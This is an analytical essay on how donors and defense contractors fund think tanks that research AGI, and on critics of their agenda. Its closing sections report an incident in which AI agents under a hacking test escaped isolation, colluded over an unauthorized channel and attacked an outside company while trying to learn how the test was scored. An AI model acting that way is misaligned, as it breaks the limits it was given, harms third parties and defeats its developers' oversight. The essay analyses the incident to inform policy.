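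The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $2 million over two years for CSET's CyberAI program, awarded in November 2019. If both foundations spread their money evenly, Open Philanthropy was paying $11 million a year at the time and Hewlett $1 million. Hewlett's grant was for research on how AI affects cyberattacks, cyber defense and accidents in cyber operations, while Open Philanthropy's two 2021 grants were for general support.

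The founding-era figures do not reliably describe CSET's present budget, because the last of the three grants was due to run out around August 2024. The Hewlett Foundation was still giving then, but only $275,000 for a year, according to its records. CSET would need either a renewal from its original funder or several new donors to replace the earlier grants.

CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that it wants supporters from diverse backgrounds and accepts money only from those who respect its intellectual independence. It bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and on gaps its staff notice. Donors have no formal role in setting that agenda, although CSET needed a donor to begin the work.

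### What defense contractors give CNAS and CSIS

CNAS and CSIS raise money from defense contractors, technology companies, foreign governments and foundations. Both list donors by contribution range instead of exact amount, so outsiders can only estimate how much each donor gave.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a less militarized foreign policy, has tried to add up such donations in its Think Tank Funding Tracker, which it updated in March 2026. It found that Pentagon contractors gave the top 50 American think tanks at least $34.7 million from 2019 to 2023. CNAS received at least $6.6 million and CSIS at least $4.1 million, together almost a third of the total.

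The words "at least" matter because the tracker uses the lowest amount consistent with each disclosure. If a think tank lists a contractor in the $100,000 to $249,999 range every year for five years, the tracker counts $500,000, but the contractor could have given almost $1.25 million. This method avoids exaggeration, which is sensible for an organization that has its own position on military spending. It also makes comparisons between think tanks unreliable, since one that reports exact sums will look more dependent on contractors than one that reports the same money in wide ranges.

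CNAS and CSIS received an average of at least $1.3 million and $0.8 million a year, respectively, from companies with an interest in the defense budget. These are meaningful sums, but an institution's total doesn't show which programs the money supported. A shipbuilder might give to CNAS for its work on the Navy and have no interest in its study of AGI.

For research on AGI, the tracker's larger weakness is that it omits philanthropy and counts an AI developer's money only if the company also qualifies as a Pentagon contractor. Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant to CSET alone was larger than the tracker's minimum total for contractor donations to all 50 think tanks over five years. A think tank funded entirely by one philanthropist would show no contractor money in the tracker and could look more independent than CNAS.

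### How much an outsider can find out

RAND publishes its audited accounts, its revenue by type of source and the names of its larger funders. It has also published its tax return for fiscal 2025 (RAND, 2026). CSET has less to publish separately because it is part of Georgetown University, which receives its grants, but its annual report for 2025 includes a donors section (CSET, 2026).

These disclosures don't show which donor paid for which research. RAND names Coefficient Giving without saying how much it gave, and Coefficient Giving discloses the amounts without listing the papers they funded. Tax returns don't help much, because charities like RAND can leave contributors' names out of the public copies. The best guide to a single paper's funding is the funding statement inside it, although the statements in the AGI center's papers usually attribute the money to gifts and operating income.

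RAND has published nearly all the details of its funding. It could fill most of the remaining gaps with one table showing how much the AGI center spends each year, and how much of that comes from operating income and from each major donor.

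## Does the money change the findings?

None of the disputes over these institutions' funding has produced an example of a donor dictating a conclusion about AGI. There are better reasons to think that donors influence which questions analysts study and who gets hired to study them. But the most relevant research is about nuclear weapons, so the argument that donors have this influence on AI research relies largely on analogy.

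Money could affect the work in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Effect | What it might look like | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated conclusions | A donor gets a recommendation changed or a project canceled | Emails, earlier drafts, accounts from staff |
| Self-censorship | An analyst drops an idea that a donor might dislike | Confidential interviews, since the analyst may never have written the idea down |
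| Choice of questions | An institution studies rogue AI because someone offered a grant for it | Topics that shift when a grant starts or ends |
| Choice of people | A donor's money goes to analysts who already agree with the donor | What those analysts published before they got the job |

The last effect is the hardest to notice because nobody has to do anything wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 qualified analysts are evenly split on whether loss of control should be a priority. A donor who wants it to be a priority pays for 20 jobs, and 16 of them go to people who agree. A Senate staffer who calls those 20 analysts will hear their honest opinions, but 80 percent of them will agree with the donor even though the field is evenly split.

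### What analysts and donors said about nuclear policy

In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas summarize their study of 45 top-ranked foreign affairs and national security think tanks. They traced the institutions' donors and interviewed think tank analysts and grant managers. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear arms, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. CSIS was one of the 45, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023).

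The interviews turned up only a few cases of outright censorship. One analyst said a project ended after a major funder intervened. Another said his think tank went bankrupt when a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons withdrew its money. He was sure the government did so because the think tank had criticized deterrence.

Self-censorship was much more common, and most of the analysts admitted to it. Several feared that bold disarmament proposals would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapons said the company gave money to improve its brand and hoped recipients would hesitate to say anything harmful to its interests. The manager said they would have gone elsewhere for solid analysis.

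Egeland and Pelopidas consider the choice of topics and institutions the most important effect, because it determines who gets paid to write. On a panel transcribed in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas extended the point to hiring. Think tanks often defend themselves by saying their analysts believe what they write. He replied that this doesn't settle the matter if the funder's expectations led the think tank to hire people with those beliefs.

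The study can't show how large these effects are. Every institution in the sample took the money, so there was no unfunded group to compare them with. The study's definition of an interested government is broad enough to cover many American allies. Most of the think tanks don't publish exact amounts, which makes it hard to test whether larger gifts have larger effects. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk about their employer.

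Pelopidas pointed out that these think tanks mostly recommend small adjustments to nuclear policy, although the United States and Russia dismantled about 80 percent of their arsenals in roughly a decade, starting in the mid-1980s. Funding might explain that caution, but analysts might also propose small changes because they think officials will accept them.

Responsible Statecraft quotes advice from the study to treat think tanks that take large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. This advice goes well beyond what the interviews can support. In their own summary, Egeland and Pelopidas say they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks and worry mainly about the effect on the field as a whole.

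### Comparing advice with donors' interests

Another approach is to compare what think tanks recommend with what their donors stand to gain. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and recommendations on the Ukraine war that would benefit the industry. He didn't try to show that the funding caused the recommendations. Contractors may give to analysts who already favor sending weapons.

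Responsible Statecraft conceded in an earlier article on nuclear-industry money (2021) that it didn't know how the donations had influenced think tanks' work. The Quincy Institute, which published both pieces, wants a less militarized foreign policy, so it had a motive to make a stronger claim if the evidence allowed one.

Single cases can show more about how influence works, though not how often it happens. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes a private report that CNAS wrote in 2016, for $250,000, on whether the United Arab Emirates should join an informal international arrangement that limits trade in missiles and drones. Michèle Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, emailed the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. He later praised the finished report and circulated it among senior officials at home. CNAS clearly let a foreign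 government help choose the report's topic, but these emails don't show that the ambassador determined its conclusions.

The Center for American Progress, which had received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, may have censored itself. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, an Emirati ally, but dropped that call after an internal email exchange. The staff may have had reasons unrelated to the funding. Someone reading only the final statement would not know that the call had been removed.

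At the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, the same ambassador got to comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Letting a donor review a draft is risky, but in this case it doesn't seem to have changed the conclusion.

### Does the analogy hold for AI?

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced grants, fellowships and personal ties. It didn't test whether papers funded by a particular donor reached different conclusions from other papers. So it shows that a donor had opportunities for influence, but not what effect the money had.

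It is also harder to say what the donor would want. A nuclear weapons manufacturer profits when the government buys more weapons, but Coefficient Giving doesn't sell anything. Critics argue that it has an indirect interest because it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which licensing rules for advanced AI would protect from smaller competitors. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of Coefficient Giving's gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in 2023.

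Mike Levine, the grantmaker's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said licensing would burden the largest developers most. Several AI experts disputed that, since big companies can afford lawyers and paperwork. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", so the companies that supposedly stood to benefit didn't all support it.

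Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that he moved his stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. So he no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity might have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Coefficient Giving's beliefs seem more likely to matter than its investments. It thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it funds people who want to study that possibility. This can lead to more papers about catastrophe even if the donor dictates nothing. But Jason Matheny was already worried about technological disasters when he came to RAND, so the money may have helped him do more of what he would have tried to do anyway.

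Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy, told the Quincy Institute panel that how funders give affects a think tank's independence more than who they are, drawing on a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Short-term project grants tie researchers to a question someone else chose, while general support lets them set their own agenda. By that standard, Coefficient Giving's gifts to RAND look fairly good, because Matheny could decide which programs got the money. But she also warned against relying on a single donor, and CSET relied on one in its first years.

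Researchers could test some of this directly. They could sort each institution's papers by topic and see whether the mix changed soon after CSET's 2021 grant ended and soon after the later jump in gifts to RAND. To study hiring, they could compare what new analysts had published before joining with what rejected applicants had published. The institutions would have to cooperate, because only they have the lists of applicants.

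### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

Matheny's tie to an AI company was more direct than any donor's. In September 2023 he was one of five initial members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, rising to a majority within four years. Its members have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to make the company balance the public's interests against its stockholders'. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the members' consent.

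RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". In the remarks Politico published, RAND didn't say whether he would recuse himself from its decisions about work that could affect AI companies.

He left the trust in December 2023. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy initiatives.

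He was therefore still on the trust when Biden signed the AI order that RAND staff had helped draft. RAND says he had no role in that work, and he couldn't have made money from the order through the trust. But a person can feel loyal to a company, or learn its plans, without owning any of it. A conflict review limited to finances would have missed such loyalty or knowledge, and RAND's brief public description of its review doesn't indicate what else it covered.

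Critics have sometimes overstated the tie. In the September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz described Matheny as a current member of the trust, although Matheny had left nine months earlier. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the Horizon Institute's board.

CNAS acquired a similar tie when, as Anthropic announced, the trust appointed CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, as a trustee. There are good reasons to want someone with his national security experience overseeing an AI company, but his appointment also means that CNAS analysts who write about AI regulation work for someone with a say in who runs one of the affected companies.

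### The House Science Committee's letter

The month Matheny left the trust, members of Congress raised a different concern about RAND. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up an AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was expected to fund outside research through it. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about those plans. The signers included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office.

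In a letter, lawmakers told NIST to put scientific merit and transparency first, and to hold anyone who received its AI safety money to the same standards as other federally funded researchers. They didn't name the organizations they had in mind, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a repost of Politico's report, cites two unnamed people who said RAND was one. The letter's footnotes also listed a recent RAND report on AI and biological threats as a worrying example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review. RAND didn't answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

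NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process for choosing its research partners and had made no decisions, according to a second repost, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). The agency's spokesperson didn't say whether officials had told committee staff in a November briefing that they planned to work with RAND. These accounts don't show whether RAND ever received an award.

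The letter is evidence that members of both parties doubted the quality and openness of the research, not that a donor had bought a conclusion. The signers also weren't trying to stop the institute. Two months later, three of the six, including Lofgren, asked for more money for it, according to Rep. Haley Stevens's office (*Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

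### What the safeguards can't reach

Peer review, the safeguard the House members wanted, works best against conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The table compares it with the other usual safeguards.

| Safeguard | Dictated conclusions | Self-censorship | Choice of questions | Choice of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Can expose a weak conclusion | Might catch an obvious omission | Little effect | None; reviewers may share the authors' views |
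| Right to publish | Keeps a donor from burying a result | Little help to someone worried about the next grant | None | None |
| Donor agreement against interference | Strong, if the institution enforces it | Weak | Works only if it also covers topics | None |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Keep out some donors | Remove those donors as a worry | Limit those donors' influence | Cover financial ties better than beliefs |
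| Disclosure | Helps readers know when to be suspicious | Little direct effect | Reveals patterns across many papers | Helps only if readers also know analysts' earlier views |

RAND says it has strict guidelines that keep funders from influencing its analysis or outcomes. These are meant to stop donors from dictating conclusions, but donors can still choose which subjects to fund. RAND's AGI center could follow the guidelines and still study only questions that interest its donors.

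A CSET spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that the center had complete discretion over its research projects and recommendations, even though Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. If so, Open Philanthropy couldn't assign topics, but CSET's leaders would still know what it cared about when they planned the next year's work.

RAND also refuses money from companies, or parts of companies, whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, according to the Quincy Institute. This policy is a stronger protection than a promise not to interfere, because RAND's analysts have no such donor to worry about. But the policy was designed for the arms industry and doesn't exclude philanthropists who have invested in AI companies, such as RAND's donor Jaan Tallinn.

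Disclosure is weakest in congressional testimony, where officials might need it most. Witnesses before House committees are supposed to fill out a form about possible conflicts of interest, but many ignore it. The Senate had no such requirement when the Quincy Institute published its study. Jim Mitre and Jeff Alstott both testified about advanced AI before Senate subcommittees. Mitre's written statement included RAND's policy on disclosing its funders, but a less careful witness could have left funding out altogether.

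Readers can't tell how much to discount a paper even from a complete list of donors. Michael Hartmann, who worked for almost 20 years at the Bradley Foundation, a conservative grantmaker, told the Quincy Institute panel that funding is relevant to judging a think tank's work but doesn't settle the question. He said the foundation asked applicants who else supported them, and its staff were reassured when another foundation had already given. If other grantmakers do the same, one large early gift can attract several more, and a single donor's interests can have a much larger effect on what researchers in a field study.

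### Findings a donor might not have wanted

The clearest counterexample to the idea that donors dictate conclusions is RAND's 2024 finding that AI models gave no significant help in planning a biological attack. RAND published it when much of its private money came from a grantmaker worried about AI and engineered diseases. If that grantmaker had wanted only alarming results, it would have had an obvious reason to suppress this study.

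The study is weaker evidence about whether money affects RAND's choice of questions, since RAND was still studying a danger the donor cared about. A donor who wants to know where the real threats are might also welcome a finding that one is smaller than expected. Nobody outside RAND can tell from one published study whether others went unpublished.

Other institutions have published work that doesn't suit a funder's apparent preferences. CNAS received several Open Philanthropy grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, but its analyst Bill Drexel argued that American talk of catastrophe was counterproductive abroad. Andrew Lohn of CSET questioned whether winning an AI race would bring any benefit, which weakens the usual reason for worrying about who wins.

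RAND's AGI work also departs from the preferences of its biggest customer, the Pentagon. Hegseth has told the Pentagon that moving too slowly is the greater risk, while RAND's Frelinger and Mueller reject an all-out race. But the Pentagon didn't commission their work, and the same advice would be stronger evidence of RAND's independence if it appeared in a study that Hegseth's office had ordered.

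### Do different donors cancel each other out?

An institution with several kinds of funders might seem less prone to bias, because each funder would push in a different direction. A government office is likely to want options it can carry out, and probably won't pay for a study of whether it should exist. A defense contractor benefits from advice to buy more equipment. A philanthropist who worries about catastrophe will tend to fund research on it.

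Having several funders does make losing one less serious. An analyst can offend a contractor who supplies 2 percent of the budget without endangering the institution, but perhaps not a donor who supplies 80 percent. In the On Think Tanks survey, a fifth of the institutions got at least 80 percent of their budget from one donor.

Funding biases cancel only when differently funded analysts answer the same question and officials read both answers. More often, funders pay for work on different subjects. If a contractor supports a CNAS paper on drones and a philanthropist supports a RAND paper on loss of control, an official who reads both gets two possibly slanted papers, and neither corrects the other.

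Some pressures are the same whoever funds the research. Think tanks that hope to host military officers have a reason to soften their criticism of the Pentagon. Officials with AI budgets, companies that sell AI to the military and philanthropists who fear AI all have reasons to think that advanced AI will matter enormously, and none has an obvious reason to pay for research showing that it won't. Such research does sometimes get funded. RAND, for example, funded the collection in which James Fearon argued that AGI wouldn't let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival.

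## What do critics say is wrong with their agenda?

Critics object to the think tanks' work on AGI for different and sometimes opposing reasons. Some say it distracts officials from harms that AI already causes, and others say it encourages an arms race with China. Skeptics of AGI think the institutions believe too much of what AI companies tell them. Several conservatives say a donor network is using experts to win regulation that would help one company, Anthropic. Each criticism applies to at least one institution or paper, but none applies to the whole field.

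### Do distant catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who attended the Senate's AI forum in 2023, called the fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The reality she had in mind was AI systems that show bias, spread misinformation, threaten copyright and weaken privacy. Licensing the most powerful models wouldn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring program. The military has similar problems, since a targeting system far short of AGI can kill people by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

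Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress can't simply address both catastrophic risks and present harms. He said it pays so little attention to technology that people who want AI rules may get only "one shot". A hearing on engineered viruses could use up the time needed for a bill on discrimination. He also asked how likely the catastrophes are. That is a fair question for RAND, because its crisis games can't be used to estimate the likelihood and Mitre didn't estimate it for the wonder weapon he described.

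RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks at the same time" as AI's other effects. CSET's spokesperson said that some of its researchers emphasize real-world harms. These replies describe the research fairly. CSIS has tested language models for biased advice about war, and RAND's games have covered mass unemployment. Donors who worry about catastrophe also probably wouldn't have spent the same money studying discrimination.

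But Hiday's answer doesn't deal with Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress, because a committee can't add hours to its week the way a think tank can add researchers. Crowding out is plausible in Congress, though nobody seems to have measured it. Counting hearings on each kind of harm before and after 2023 would be a start, but it wouldn't show what Congress would have done without the warnings. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill on biased software, had already died in Congress before RAND took up AGI.

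There is less sign of crowding out at the Pentagon. The largest recent reduction in its ability to catch faulty weapons came from Hegseth's cut to the testing office, which had nothing to do with AGI. The department has not been persuaded by warnings of extinction, either. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone but considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. RAND studies both, so some of its work would be worth doing even if Marcus is right about extinction.

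### Does talk of a race feed the race?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this agenda contributes to "deep hype" about AGI, and names RAND. The paper defines deep hype as a promise to transform civilization at some undefined future time, which makes the promise nearly impossible to check now. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product disappoints people, but hype about AGI can last much longer because its promoters can keep saying that AGI is close without having to deliver it.

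The paper says that "the military think tank Rand Corporation" and others compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race between the United States and China. These warnings make AGI look like a tool for dominating the world, although nobody knows whether or when it will be feasible. The companies trying to build it then become strategic assets, which gives them more say over their own regulation and makes huge investments look like a matter of national security. The paper's example is Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that Trump endorsed.

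RAND's recommendations are hard to reconcile with this account. In a May 2025 interview with RAND, Mitre warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI "might spur the Chinese to race us there". The AGI Rideout strategy rejects an all-out race, and Chase and Marcellino found reasons to cooperate with China on all five of Mitre's problems. An official who followed this advice would fund backup systems and diplomacy before a crash program.

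Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't discuss any of that work and mentions RAND in only one sentence. Stargate is also a poor example of RAND's influence, because the companies announced it in January 2025, a month before Mitre and Predd published their five problems.

A deeper weakness of the theory is that it counts fears about AGI as hype, along with promises. A RAND paper that warned against racing would still treat AGI as enormously important, so the theory would count it as hype too. Almost nothing RAND could publish, short of dismissing AGI, would count against the theory. This makes the theory hard to test, in some of the same ways that the paper says predictions of AGI are.

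An institution can encourage a race without recommending one. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots game often responded to a Chinese AGI program by recommending more American investment. The program was fictional, but players might have left more convinced that the race is real.

The charge fits SCSP, the US-China commission and CNAS's Bill Drexel much better, since they all wanted the United States to pull ahead. But if CNAS's later study is right about Beijing's priorities, a crash program would respond to a race that China has only partly joined.

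### Do they take the AI companies' word for it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the best-known alternative to the companies' account in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet and, like them, to take decades to change the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. They argue that the last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a model can pass the bar exam long before a law firm trusts it with client work.

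If they are right, officials learn mainly about the first step from an AI company's news about its latest model, while a government's plans depend more on the last step. RAND's case for taking AGI seriously begins with the people who build AI. When asked in the interview how AI would develop over the next five years, Mitre said he didn't know, then described "what we hear from a lot of the technologists" who think AGI may be near.

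Many of those technologists work for companies that need investors. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that their changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI by a financial benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits.

RAND replies that its argument doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive. Mitre and Predd didn't try to guess whether it would come in years, in decades or never. They argued only that its effects would be large enough to justify preparing now.

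The strength of that reply depends on the cost of the preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contingency plan costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage in an AGI emergency. The plan is worth buying if the chance of the emergency is above 1 percent. A national program that costs $100 billion and brings benefits of $200 billion only if AGI is near is worth buying if the chance that AGI is near is above 50 percent. Mitre's requests for plans and experiments are more like the first case, so an official can accept them while doubting that AGI is near. SCSP's request for several AGI programs is more like the second, and depends heavily on its claim that AGI is coming soon.

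Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute RAND's one prediction, doubting that the effects of advanced AI would be sudden, however capable the models became. If the effects arrive over decades, the government can adjust as it goes, and a plan for a wonder weapon is much less useful. But RAND is closer to their position than this disagreement suggests. Mitre points out that adopting a military technology usually matters more than inventing it, and Frelinger and Mueller expect a long and uneven transition. All of them recommend making society more resilient.

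Hacking may be the most important exception to slow adoption. A hospital takes years to change how it treats patients, but an attacker can use a new method against its computers the same day. So an official could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about most of the economy and still want a plan for a sudden change in cyberwarfare.

The critics are therefore right about where the idea of imminent AGI comes from, but wrong to suggest that the institutions never check for themselves. RAND's 2024 biological study, for example, tested whether a danger was real.

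### Is a donor network buying regulation?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the conservative charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks has since called organizations tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families".

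Anthropic sells access to closed models. Wilcox (2026) argues in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* that it therefore stands to gain if Washington becomes suspicious of open-weight models, which anyone can download. He says the company has also lobbied for limits on chip exports, and argues that it benefits from think tanks, media projects and advocacy groups that share its worries, some of which get money from its early backer Dustin Moskovitz.

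*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a Washington Examiner investigation published in September 2026, reports that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn the public about AI's possible harms, which is different work from advising the Pentagon. An earlier Examiner story, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, was about the Tarbell Center, which places journalists in newsrooms and calls Open Philanthropy its largest donor. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses donors of funding "captive think tanks", but it gives the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as examples, and neither is a defense think tank.

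The accusation involves defense think tanks in two cases. One is CSET, the subject of the Washington Examiner's April 2026 story about Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House. In letters quoted there, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using such arrangements to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". Wilcox strengthens the case a little by noting that Anthropic later hired Tarun Chhabra, who had gone from CSET to the National Security Council.

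The other is RAND's partnership with METR on Canary. Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund the organizations that support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

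Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. The foundation may have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. Forbes has estimated its holding at up to 0.8 percent of the company, which could have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

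Other replies concern motive. Albergotti thinks Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believe their warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. That is a good argument about the companies, but it doesn't cover donors. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misread them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration see its attacks as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

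American officials were seeking chip controls years before Anthropic raised its first large investment, which weakens this explanation of the controls. Chhabra also joined Anthropic after his government work. It is more likely that the company hired someone who already agreed with it than that he was helping a future employer.

AI companies don't agree on regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes two rival political groups funded by the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund Leading the Future, which spent millions opposing a New York politician who wrote an AI safety law. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which supports regulation.

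The strongest part of the charge is the economic objection that licensing would protect the leading companies. It isn't a particularly conservative objection, since Raji and Venkatasubramanian made it too, and it applies to the licensing plan of RAND's Jeff Alstott regardless of who funded his work. But neither Biden's order nor Trump's June 2026 order required licenses, and any attempt by a donor network to buy a licensing law has so far failed.

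### Alarmist and militarist at once

These critics contradict each other about what warnings of AI catastrophe accomplish. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the warnings help technology investors escape democratic control, while Sacks thinks they are a campaign for more regulation. RAND's record in 2023 fits Sacks's description better, because its researchers proposed rules that companies would have had to follow. SCSP's plan for generals and infrastructure banks is closer to what Belsunces Gonçalves describes.

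An institution attacked from both sides can still be wrong, since it could exaggerate the dangers of both rogue AI and China in the same year, or even in the same paper. More often, different analysts at the same institution hold the views that critics attack, as Drexel and Caleb Withers did at CNAS.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The argument about rogue AI has included a real case since July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

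METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

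This is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for a time. They left the space OpenAI had given them, worked together without permission and harmed an outside company, and OpenAI did not identify them until a week after the attack ended. But once it knew, it moved to contain them. Loss of control in the full sense, where people can no longer stop a system, is much worse. Trying to find out how a test is scored is also far from resisting shutdown, the behavior Mitre described to the Senate.

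The attack is very limited evidence about AGI. The agents were good at hacking, the skill under test. Their success doesn't show whether they could run a factory or plan a military campaign, but it does show that an AI system can escape its developer's supervision without matching people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it a failure of ordinary computer security, with ordinary remedies such as tighter isolation and better monitoring. Someone more worried about AGI could reply that these precautions will have to hold against much more capable agents.

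The attack weakens the first charge, about present harms. In 2023, critics could call autonomous AI cyberattacks science fiction. By the summer of 2026, they were a present harm, though still a much smaller one than the catastrophes in RAND's games.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* argues that effective altruists used the attack in a planned campaign to slow AI development. Much of its evidence is the investigators' friendships, past employers, donors and online forum accounts. It also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over AI risk, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. The timing suggests preparation, which is normal when someone wants publicity. None of this evidence casts doubt on the attack itself, which OpenAI acknowledged despite having good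 reason to play it down. The article's targets include METR and Redwood, but not RAND, CSET, CNAS or CSIS.

### Had the think tanks seen it coming?

They had foreseen this general kind of event. Mitre's Senate testimony described an AI escaping onto the internet. The players in Robot Insurgency, like Hugging Face, didn't know at first that AI agents were behind the attack. CSET had also warned that a company's internal systems might surprise outsiders.

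RAND's imaginary agents killed people and seized factories, while the real ones broke into a software company over a test score. Researchers outside the think tanks had worried for years about AI escaping control, so RAND and CSET deserve credit more for bringing the possibility to officials than for thinking of it. RAND's players did identify the need to find out quickly whether an attacker is a country, a criminal group or an AI, and the attack confirmed that need.

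The biggest gap in their agenda concerns testing. RAND, CNAS and CSIS all want more of it, but this attack began in a test. Testers have to let a model use a dangerous skill in order to measure it, so more tests without better isolation would give agents more chances to escape. RAND's security levels for model weights are meant to stop people from breaking in and stealing a model, and testing laboratories now also need a standard for containing the models they test.
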